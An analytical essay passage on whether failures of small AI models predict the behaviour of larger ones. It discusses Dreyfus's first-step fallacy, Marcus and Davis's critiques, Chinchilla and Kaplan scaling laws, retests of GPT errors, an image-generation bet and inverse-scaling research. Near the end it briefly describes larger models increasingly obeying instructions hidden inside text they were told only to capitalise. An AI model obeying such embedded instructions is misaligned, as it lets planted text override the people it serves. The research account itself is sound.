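Lighthill's evidence was mostly a list of failures. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, thought AI's successes were misleading as well. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming the first step fallacy. People commit it when they call an early result a "first step" and so assume that the remaining steps exist and lead to the goal. Dreyfus compares them to someone who climbs a hill and feels sure he will reach the sky if he keeps going.

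*Perceptrons* gives a technical example of how this can happen. Many people liked the idea of storing a perceptron's weights in simple analogue devices. Minsky and Papert calculated that for certain patterns, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest can grow faster than exponentially with the number of points. Such a machine might work well on a tiny picture, but beyond about 20 points no simple analogue device could store the weights. They saw no good in experiments that ignore limits that appear "as soon as the small model is scaled up to a usable size".

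In terms of the likelihood argument, Dreyfus's objection is that methods that will eventually fail often pass the early tests, so passing them is little evidence that a method will keep working. This was a fair criticism of much early AI, where programs worked on a table top with a few coloured blocks. The objection is weaker when a method has improved steadily over a long series of harder tests, since fewer of the methods that will eventually fail would get that far.

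Dreyfus also went further than his argument allows when he wrote that there was no reason to think AI researchers were making progress, or that AI was possible at all. Pointing out the fallacy doesn't support this, because a first step that guarantees nothing may still be in the right direction. Papert mentions the critics who complained that the Wright brothers' short hop on a beach did not prove that useful air transport was feasible. They were right, but useful air transport followed anyway. Papert thought AI had an extra difficulty, because people count a short flight as a flight but call a little intelligence stupidity. It is hard to tell from one feeble performance whether a machine has taken a first step.

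### Marcus and Davis on world models

Gary Marcus's criticism of language models is the best-known modern version of the missing-idea view. He developed much of it with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist and expert on common-sense reasoning. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus accepts that newer models get many of the old examples right, but he expects whole classes of error to persist. He and Davis had tried about 150 examples on GPT-3 and sorted the problems into six groups: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs.

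In 2022 people discovered that GPT-3 did better on some tests if the question ended with "Let's think step by step". Davis added this to a question about a cow that had died the day before, and asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3's response allowed a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow, and gave nine months as the answer. OpenAI could easily train a later model to get this question right. Marcus and Davis would say that the later model still didn't understand what death is, and would soon make a similar mistake.

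They also had reasonable doubts about how much the improvements showed. The companies kept their training data secret, so a model might have been trained on the published examples. And Davis pointed out that Scott Alexander had retested only the questions the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the older model got right and the newer one got wrong.

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus said he regarded these failures as evidence and had never called them proof. He put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, and the chance that it needs symbol manipulation, meaning explicit operations on stored statements and variables, at 80%. Alexander's figures were 60% and 34%, so he too thought a shift was more likely than not. Marcus added that he might be right that AI needs a new idea but wrong about which one. He said he would post a video admitting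 he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films, and answer subtle questions about the characters.

Marcus thinks the missing idea is a *world model*. *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025) defines this as a lasting, stable and updatable internal record of the things in some part of the world. An ant uses one to track its position as it wanders, so that it can go straight home. An ordinary chess program also has one, since it stores which piece is on which square. ChatGPT could correctly explain that a queen cannot jump over a knight, and then try to make that move in a game. Marcus thinks it had learned sentences about chess and common sequences of moves, but had no reliable record of the board.

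If this is right, it could make a failure independent of size. But the argument is much weaker than the one about exclusive-or, which covers every possible setting of the weights. Marcus shows that nobody built an explicit world model into these systems and that their behaviour often suggests they lack one, but not that training can never produce one. He accepts one apparent counterexample himself, a network trained on the board game Othello in which researchers found what seemed to be a model of the board.

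A class of error as broad as "physical reasoning" also counts as unsolved for as long as anyone can find a single mistake in it, and people make such mistakes too. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures in GPT-4 within a day. He allowed that there might be fewer howlers per attempt and that it might take three paragraphs instead of one to trip the model up, so a critic could win that bet while the models were improving quickly.

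By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and 99% with different supporting software. The test's organisers reported that the model wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of each puzzle, recording where the parts were and what each control did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" because he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. He said the key question was how robust the ability was, and complained that outsiders did not know how the system worked.

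That last point matters for judging who was right. If OpenAI's engineers added special machinery for handling symbols, it took an extra idea to achieve what size alone had not. If the ability came from more training of much the same kind of network, Marcus was right that world models are important but wrong about what it takes to get them. In November 2026, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, he still described language models as unreliable and cited studies in which companies saw little return on their spending. Returns depend on prices and on how companies use the models, so these studies are weak evidence about what goes on inside the models.

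Other researchers agree that something is missing but have different ideas of what it is. Fortune (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wants machines to form their models of the world by observing it instead of by predicting text. Fei-Fei Li, whose ImageNet dataset helped start the deep learning boom, founded a company around understanding three-dimensional space. All three can point to the same mistakes by the same language models, so those mistakes don't show which of the three is right.

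### Asking for the reason

These arguments suggest that before treating a small system's failure as a forecast, one should ask why it failed and whether the reason would still apply to a system a thousand or a million times larger.

The answer can matter far more than the failure itself. In the earlier example with invented numbers, failing a very hard test lowered someone's confidence in a method only from 50% to about 49%. Suppose they then hear an argument that the method must fail at every size, and after checking it they think there is an 80% chance that it is correct and applies to this method. That leaves a 20% chance that the method isn't ruled out, in which case their confidence would still be about 50%, so their overall confidence should fall to about 10%. The argument about exclusive-or is strong enough that nobody needs to test a threshold unit to know it will fail.

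Much then depends on what "this method" includes. The parity theorem applies to perceptrons of a particular design, and the search arithmetic applies to programs that try every possibility. In both cases, a fairly modest design change avoids the problem. Someone who predicts failure should therefore say which changes would count as a new idea. Marcus partly did this when he specified a GPT-10 with nothing added except size.

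When the reason given for a failure is an unproven diagnosis, like the lack of a world model, people can test what it predicts about larger systems. They could write new questions of each kind for every new model, keep them out of the training data, and record how often each model fails. If size doesn't help, the failure rate should stay roughly level as the models grow. A steady fall would suggest that small size was at least part of the reason.

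## The view that careful small experiments predict large systems

A wrong answer gives very little information about how close a model came to the right one. Suppose a newer version of GPT-2 gives "three" trophies a probability of 10%, up from 1%. It may well still answer "five", but its loss on "three" has fallen from 4.6 to 2.3 nats. People who plan large training runs therefore mostly measure loss on a series of small models of different sizes.

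This practice has led to a third view, that small experiments can predict a good deal about a large system if researchers measure something that changes smoothly with size. They also have to get each small model to perform nearly as well as it can, which is much harder than it sounds.

### The formula

The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to the results of over 400 training runs:

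loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*N* is the number of parameters in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in its training text. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from their training runs.

- *E* is the floor, the loss that a perfect predictor would have. It is above zero because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue.
- *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters. *A* sets its size, and *a* sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
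- *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra loss that comes from training for a limited time on a limited amount of text. *B* and *b* work in the same way.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The table applies these values to three imaginary models.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Floor | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
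|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1.817 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1.817 | 0.072 | 0.356 | 2.24 |

The second and third models both use a hundred times as much compute as the first. The one that divides the increase evenly between size and text does better. Even an infinitely large model trained on 20 billion tokens would only reach a loss of 2.17, because the part of the loss caused by limited text would remain.

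### Forecasts of large runs

OpenAI wanted forecasts because engineers can train a small model many times with different settings, but a run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat that way. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI fitted a simpler formula, loss = aC^b + c, where *C* is compute, *c* is the floor and *b* is negative. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any of the run's early results, and measured the loss on code from its own software that it had kept out of the training data. The forecast was very accurate, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation because OpenAI did not publish the model's size or compute.

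The engineers also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises, from the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and one that solves it once in a hundred will both usually fail on a single try. The engineers therefore estimated pass rates from many attempts, and found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Leaving out the hardest problems limits the result, because small models fail almost completely on them.

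Marin's *About Delphi* describes a more recent forecast, for a family of openly released language models. The team registered its prediction in advance and made it with 300 times less compute than the run it was predicting. That run, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, ended within 0.2% of the predicted loss. The approach also works outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a law to small models of particle collisions and then trained five larger ones, all of which came within 0.7% of the prediction.

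Other forecasts are much less accurate. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) used models with 14 and 30 million parameters to predict the loss of models with 60 to 600 million, some of which were trained on the same text dozens of times. The typical error was about 8%. The researchers regarded this as a clean transfer from small to large, but 8% is a large error given that a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 16% in the table above.

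### How small models misled Kaplan

The same kind of experiment once led researchers to give the field bad advice. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) studied how developers should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data", and concluded that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. By this rule, a developer with a thousand times more compute should use about 155 times more parameters but only 6 or 7 times more text.

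Developers followed the advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that both exponents should be about 0.5, so a thousandfold increase in compute calls for about 32 times more parameters and 32 times more training text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and the much larger Megatron-Turing model on a wide range of tests.

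Kaplan and colleagues had themselves noticed that if they extended their equations far enough, the loss they predicted from compute fell below what the slowly growing amount of text should allow. They expected their laws to fail at or before that point, which they put at nearly 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Gopher's training run took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the two studies' answers differed because of the *learning rate*, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. It is a *hyperparameter*, a setting that developers choose before training and that training does not adjust. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for short and long runs.

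Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by imitating Kaplan's set-up and then correcting one choice after another. They analysed over 900 training runs, on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. The table gives their results on one of two datasets; results on the other were similar.

| Set-up | Estimated exponent for parameters |
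|---|---|
| Kaplan's choices | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each size, with a constant learning rate after the warm-up | 0.50 |

(Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88. The published 0.73 includes a correction for the number of tokens per update.)

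The final layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the computation by about 10% in the larger models, but by about 90% in the smallest. The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues made it last 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, at every size. Small models with little compute should have finished training by then, and needed extra text to get through the warm-up. This made small models seem to need more text than they did, so the best amount of text seemed to grow slowly with model size. Each update also used about half a million tokens, which left the small models with only a few hundred updates. The timetable that Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected made little difference.

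Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found part of the same explanation by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted a model's embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. These are a tiny share of a large model's parameters, but they make up about half the total in a model with 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan had studied, also leaving out the embedding parameters, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, although the formula implies about 0.5.

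All these choices distort small models more than large ones, so they change the slope of the curve. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warm-up and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats in the smallest runs, and hardly at all in the largest. Checking how well the curve fit the data would not have revealed the problem. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, Porian and colleagues' reproduction of Kaplan's mistaken law scored 0.999, and the corrected law scored 0.997.

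Hoffmann and colleagues, who corrected Kaplan, made a smaller mistake of their own. They estimated the best balance in three ways, and in the one using the formula above, their software stopped before it had found the best constants. The constants it returned implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla was trained on about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from the colours of the dots in a published chart, fitted the formula again and got about 20. Mistakes like this can be hard to find because many papers don't give enough detail for anyone to repeat the work, according to *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers.

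### Hundreds of settings for each size

After these episodes, many researchers decided that scaling laws were unreliable in models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that the laws hold in much smaller models, and that researchers miss them because they don't tune the models thoroughly enough. Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022), in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, had already warned that the laws appear in small models only after careful tuning and repeated runs.

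Lourie and colleagues trained language models of seven sizes, from 4 to 268 million parameters, each about twice as large as the one before. They varied seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate and the number of text passages per update, and chose the values at random from wide ranges. The learning rate could vary by a factor of 10,000. They tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest. They then fitted the formula to the best results from models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used the next two sizes to decide on their methods, and kept the 268-million-parameter models for the final test.

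To find out how much the search mattered, they repeated the fit as if they had tried fewer combinations. With 4 per size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable estimate. With 64, a law was clearly visible, but it predicted the results of larger models poorly. The law was accurate only with 256.

Their other choices mattered less. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared error on the largest models by 98%, but a rough law was visible without this step. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. That result doesn't necessarily contradict Pearce and Song, who studied how to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text, and whose smallest simulated models had under a thousand parameters.

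Small models need so much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random combinations therefore has about a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and about a 73% chance with the larger one. A margin of 0.1 bits per character is also generous. At about four characters per token, it is nearly 0.3 nats per token, while the hundredfold increase in compute in the earlier example lowered the loss by only 0.4.

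Lourie and colleagues also estimated that the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter near the best combination fell from about two in the small models to one in the larger ones. In an idealised calculation that ignores random variation between runs, a search that takes 100 tries when two hyperparameters matter takes about 14 when only one does, and nearly 900 when three do.

Each training run at this size takes little compute. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. The smallest models train in under an hour on a single graphics chip.

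### A test on an old design question

Lourie and colleagues then tried their approach on the question of where to put normalization in a transformer, which had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Transformers are the networks behind today's language models, and their normalization layers rescale the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a steady range. The original 2017 design normalized after adding each block's output to its input (*post-norm*). A 2018 design normalized before the block instead (*pre-norm*). A 2019 study mostly favoured pre-norm but found post-norm better for translation between languages with plenty of training text. Other researchers settled the question in 2020 by showing mathematically why pre-norm makes the early part of training easier.

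The new experiment used models of 4 and 34 million parameters to fit the laws, and models of 134 million to check them. In total, it used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. For pre-norm, it tried 128 combinations of settings at each size. Because post-norm was harder to tune, it tried about 512 at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. Good settings were still scarcer for post-norm, and became only slightly more common as the models grew. Pre-norm also scaled better across these sizes.

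For much larger models, the prediction depended on an assumption about the floor, *E*. The curves predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm if each design had its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both had the same one. The researchers chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better in the range where they trusted the curves most. The field had already made the same choice, and the researchers knew this, so the experiment is weaker evidence than a correct forecast about an open question.

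### How far the curves can reach

Small runs generally give poor estimates of the floor, *E*. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to several separate samples of their small runs. The curves agreed closely near the data and then spread apart, largely because the estimates of *E* differed greatly between samples. Small models are still well above the floor, so their losses contain little information about where it is.

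Errors also grow as forecasts extend further beyond the sizes tested. Suppose researchers already know the floor, train models of four sizes, each twice the last, and forecast the loss of a model twice the size of the largest. By the equations in Lourie and colleagues' appendix, an error at the largest of the four sizes carries over to the forecast in full, while half of an error at the smallest carries over, in the opposite direction. If bad settings make the smallest model's loss above the floor 10% too high, the method appears to improve faster with size than it does, and the forecast is about 5% too low. For a model ten doublings larger than the largest one trained, the forecast is about a quarter too low.

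The standard formula may also be slightly wrong. *Skaling* (2026) compared it with a newer formula on large collections of runs. In the comparisons that included a distant forecast, the standard formula's error was three to seven times as large on that forecast as within the range of the fitted data.

OpenAI and Marin nevertheless made good forecasts over much larger increases in size than the eightfold one that Lourie and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that they could afford to forecast from larger models, which are easier to tune and closer to the floor. Selection may also contribute, since a company has less reason to publish a failed forecast, though this is less of a concern when a team registers its forecast in advance.

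*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) also points out that small runs alone cannot establish that small runs predict large ones. Somebody has to train the large model and check. Developers have done this many times for transformers that predict text, so a careful small experiment with a transformer is fairly good evidence about larger ones. A small experiment with an unfamiliar design lacks that support.

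Changes in the training text also make prediction harder. Lourie and colleagues rely on the finding that models with equal loss have similar abilities, which holds only if the models learned from the same text. Researchers use small models to choose training text, but *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that even a minor change in the learning rate can change which dataset looks best.

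### Failures caused by bad settings

A small model may fail because it is too small, because its method is missing something, or because its settings were wrong. Bad settings make a sound method more likely to fail a small test, so the failure is weaker evidence against the method. This effect is strongest in the smallest models, where good settings are rarest.

Some of the disappointing networks of the 1980s may also have been poorly tuned as well as small, because nobody could try 256 combinations of settings when a single run took days. Lourie and colleagues can't establish this, because they tested modern transformers with at least 4 million parameters.

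Comparisons between methods can also mislead. An established method has usually had years of tuning by many people, while a new one may have had only a few hours. Giving both the same number of tuning attempts is fairer, but it still favours whichever is easier to tune. That may be reasonable, since a design that is better in theory is of little use if nobody can find settings that make it work.

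Researchers can blame a model's failure on bad settings, because there is always another combination to try. Lourie and colleagues offer a partial solution. When a random search has come close to the best possible settings, its best scores should follow a particular statistical pattern, which researchers can check for. If they find it, more searching is unlikely to help much, and a model that still does badly has some other problem.

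## What became of the failures recorded in earlier models

Most people who recorded failures in language models typed in questions and published the wrong answers, without first training a careful series of models. A year or two later, somebody gave the same questions to a newer model. These retests make a rough natural experiment, because critics had offered the failures as evidence about the method, and the newer models were built on much the same method.

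### Fifteen prompts

In 2022 Scott Alexander took nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in Marcus's 2020 article and gave them to an advanced version of GPT-3. He published all the answers, with his marks, on Astral Codex Ten.

| Prompt | GPT-2 | Later GPT-3 | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | five | three | right |
| Four plates with one cookie on each | 24 | 4 | right |
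| Keys left in a pub before going home | in a little tower in England | in my purse | wrong |
| What remains when a water bottle breaks | 6 to 8 drops of beer | a third of a litre | wrong |
| Drinking a bottle of hydrochloric acid | you get sick of it | you probably die | right |
| Dropping an anvil on your foot | it cramps | it bleeds | doubtful |
| Growing up in Mykonos, speaking fluent... | Creole | Greek | right |
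| Growing up in Trenton, speaking fluent... | Spanish | Spanish | doubtful |
| Growing up in Hamburg, speaking fluent... | English | German | right |

GPT-3 therefore got five right, or seven if the doubtful ones are counted. Alexander thought some of the prompts were unfair. For example, hardly anyone from Trenton, New Jersey, would bother to say they speak fluent English, so Spanish is a sensible guess. When he asked about the person's first language instead, GPT-3 answered English, and when he asked directly where the keys were, it said they were on the table in the bar.

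Alexander then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed in 2020. One described a dining table too wide for a doorway. The original's solution was to saw the door in half, while the newer version's was to take the legs off the table. Another prompt described someone drinking a glass of cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice added. In the original's continuation the drinker was now dead, while in the newer version's the drinker took a cautious sip. He scored the newer version 4.5 out of 6 on this round.

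The stricter count gives 9.5 out of 15, or 63%. He also put the questions to a five-year-old, who got 73%, as Astral Codex Ten reported soon afterwards. Her mistakes don't show that her kind of brain can never learn to reason. In 2023, GPT-4 answered all fifteen prompts correctly.

### What a list of failures leaves out

These scores exaggerate the pace of progress because the lists contain only prompts that the older model got wrong. Ernest Davis objects that such a retest cannot detect backsliding. Suppose two equally good models each answer half of all prompts correctly, at random. The second would correctly answer about half of the prompts the first got wrong, and so would appear to be an improvement.

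If two models each have an even chance of answering any prompt correctly, the first will get about 50 out of 100 prompts wrong, and the second will get about 25 of those 50 right. Retesting only those failures shows the score rising from zero to about 50%, although neither model is better than the other. It misses the 25 or so prompts that the first model got right and the second would get wrong. The first model would also get about half of its own failures right if it were retested on them.

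GPT-2's answers were erratic. Marcus gave it a prompt saying that a man came from Delphi and that Delphi was in Greece, and had it complete a sentence about the language the man probably spoke. The three completions shown in The Gradient are Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic".

GPT-3's five to seven right answers on the nine prompts in the table were probably a real improvement on GPT-2 rather than chance. GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark of Marcus's own. If it had the same chance on each of the nine prompts, a second attempt would fix about two of them, and would fix five or more only about 2% of the time. This estimate is rough because the benchmark had different questions.

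The second round is much weaker evidence. The six prompts came from a larger set of about 80, which Marcus and Davis (2020) used for 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, running most prompts at two settings. In 2022 they ran the whole set again on the newer GPT-3. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports that the success rate rose only from 45% to 50%. Some answers got worse. In one prompt, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. The old version correctly gave the total as seven, but the new one gave five.

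If the newer model answers half of such prompts correctly, with its errors scattered at random, it should fix three out of any six old failures on average, and four or more about a third of the time. Alexander's 4.5 out of 6 could therefore have come from a model that was no better than the original.

That doesn't prove there was no improvement. With only 80 prompts, a true gain of 15 percentage points could easily have appeared as five. The marking was also strict. One answer about eating soup failed because it suggested asking a waiter for a fork, as well as a spoon or a straw. Davis and Marcus agreed that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers and that its errors were subtler, which a count of errors doesn't measure.

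Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's list of tests contains a real case of the selection effect. Before testing GPT-3 in 2020, they tried out prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled sensibly. GPT-3 then succeeded in 45% of the tests using the remaining prompts. The game's version may have been a little worse, but much of that 45% was probably chance, since GPT-3 can answer the same prompt differently on a second try. Marcus and Davis warned readers not to take the totals seriously.

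### Leaked questions and extra training

Marcus and Davis worried that the newer models had seen the published questions, and *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) raised a similar suspicion, that OpenAI was correcting particular answers on purpose. The writer had asked GPT-3 to explain a supposed statistical link involving Donald Trump's tweets, and it had rambled about the prices of corn and krill. Later, GPT-3 gave the same sensible reply every time it was asked that question, saying that there was no known reason for the correlation.

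The repetition looks suspicious, but the newer GPT-3 repeated itself on other questions too. When Alexander and Davis separately gave it a prompt about a lawyer who has only a bathing suit to wear to court, the first fifteen words of its two replies were almost identical. Alexander also tested each published question alongside a similar one of his own, and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand.

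GPT-4's perfect score is harder to trust because by 2023 the prompts had been on the internet for up to three years, some with correct answers alongside. GPT-4 did handle a couple of reworded versions, which is mildly reassuring. Lucky guessing can't explain the score, since a model that is right half the time would get fifteen out of fifteen about once in 33,000 attempts.

The newer models also differed from the older ones in more than size. According to Marcus, the GPT-3 that Alexander used was InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had trained further, partly by reinforcement learning. If he was right, the six prompts compared two differently trained versions of GPT-3, and any improvement may have had nothing to do with size.

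### The bet about pictures

A bet avoids some of these problems, because both sides agree on the test before anyone knows the result. Alexander made one in June 2022 about OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which tended to draw the right objects and combine them wrongly. If someone asked for a fox wearing lipstick in an astronaut's arms, the astronaut might end up with the lipstick. A commenter called Vitor thought that this came from the lack of a real model of the world, and that fixing it might be as hard as creating human-level AI. Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix it. They bet $100 on whether the best image model of 1 June 2025 could draw these scenes:

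- in stained glass, a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven holding a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- as pixel art, a farmer inside a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands

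The model would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any dispute.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | the same Imagen pictures | 1 | Surge AI |
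| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander, unofficially |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* claimed victory in September 2022. Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander had replaced the people in his prompts with robots. He judged that it had succeeded on the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Google had announced Imagen in May, so he reckoned that a model good enough to win had existed before he made the bet.

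His readers protested, and Surge AI, a company that pays people to rate the output of AI systems, offered to judge. Its raters accepted only the cat. None of the llamas had a bell on its tail, the robot was not recognisably a farmer, and most of the basketballs weren't red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. In January 2024 the company tested two newer models. DALL-E 3 got nine of ten cats and two of ten farmers right, but none of the other scenes. All fifty of Midjourney's pictures failed. Users of prediction markets had given Alexander a 62% chance of winning at that stage.

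He won on the agreed date. ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first attempt, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Gwern agreed, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

That result was much better than the rules required. With ten attempts per prompt, a model that draws a scene correctly only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of getting it right at least once, so a model could have met the terms of the bet while getting most of its pictures wrong.

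In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but not that AI had mastered *compositionality*, roughly the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts. The prompts had been public for three years, and he pointed out that a company can train a model on many variations of a known problem without solving the general one. He asked ChatGPT 4o for five figures in a row on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times running. In one attempt the man had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel.

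Leaked prompts can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT 4o also correctly drew a new scene of Marcus's, a scientist at a nightclub with a red basketball balanced on a blue frisbee. But the model could not get everything right at once when Alexander asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven with a key.

Simple arithmetic shows why both men could find support in the same model. Suppose a model gets each detail of a picture right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will draw a scene with four details correctly about 66% of the time, and one with twelve details about 28% of the time. At 99% per detail, the figures are 96% and 89%. A critic can find a failure by adding details, however good the model is, so the number of details needed to produce a failure is much more informative than the fact that one exists. That number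 seems to have risen a good deal between 2022 and 2025.

Marcus predicted that easy counterexamples would still turn up at the end of 2027, which has not arrived yet, because of limitations inherent in language models. The bet itself concerned only what a model could do by a certain day, so its outcome does not show whether the improvement came from size, better training data or a new design.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

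Some researchers looked for *inverse scaling*, where performance on a task gets worse as models get larger. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a public contest to find such tasks, with a top prize of $100,000. They received 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes, but no entry met the standard for a first or second prize.

The contest isolated the effect of size much better than the retests had, because the organisers ran each task on several families of models, and the models within each family differed mainly in size. The organisers also included models that entrants could not use, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one family. People found the tasks easy and agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

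In one task, models had to complete a quotation beginning "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ended in the word "heavy". The larger the model, the more likely it was to write "fonder". Another task added "not" to ordinary quiz questions, so that a model had to choose whether a beagle is *not* a type of dog or *not* a type of pigeon. Small models guessed and were right about half the time, while many larger ones did worse.

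McKenzie and colleagues suggest that some tasks contain an easier problem that distracts models from the real one. A small model cannot handle the quiz format, so it guesses. A medium-sized model connects beagles with dogs but fails to account for the "not", so it is consistently wrong. A still larger model might account for the "not" and answer correctly. Scores would then fall and later rise with model size, even though ability had grown throughout.

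Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then recovered on six of the eleven tasks, rose throughout on one, and still showed inverse scaling on the other four. They warned that this did not mean the tasks were solved, since on several of them the largest PaLM still did no better than the smallest.

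GPT-4's results were mixed too. It was nearly perfect on a logic task that most earlier large models had failed, but on the quotations it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. The logic task stated that if John has a pet then he has a dog, and that he has no dog, and asked whether it follows that he has no pet. Many of the smallest models had scored close to 100% on this, but the correct answer to every question in the set was "Yes", so a model that always said yes would get full marks without following the logic.

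Performance could also improve with scale and then decline. In one task, the model had to capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them, and one of the sentences told it to list the Seven Dwarves. Models got better at this up to about 10^21 FLOP of training and then got worse, so extrapolating the early trend would have wrongly predicted further improvement. The decline probably happened because larger models are better at following instructions, including the ones they should ignore.

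By 2025 developers had models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave three of these models nine of the contest's tasks. All three scored above 98% on the logic task, and on most of the others their scores held steady or improved as they reasoned for longer.

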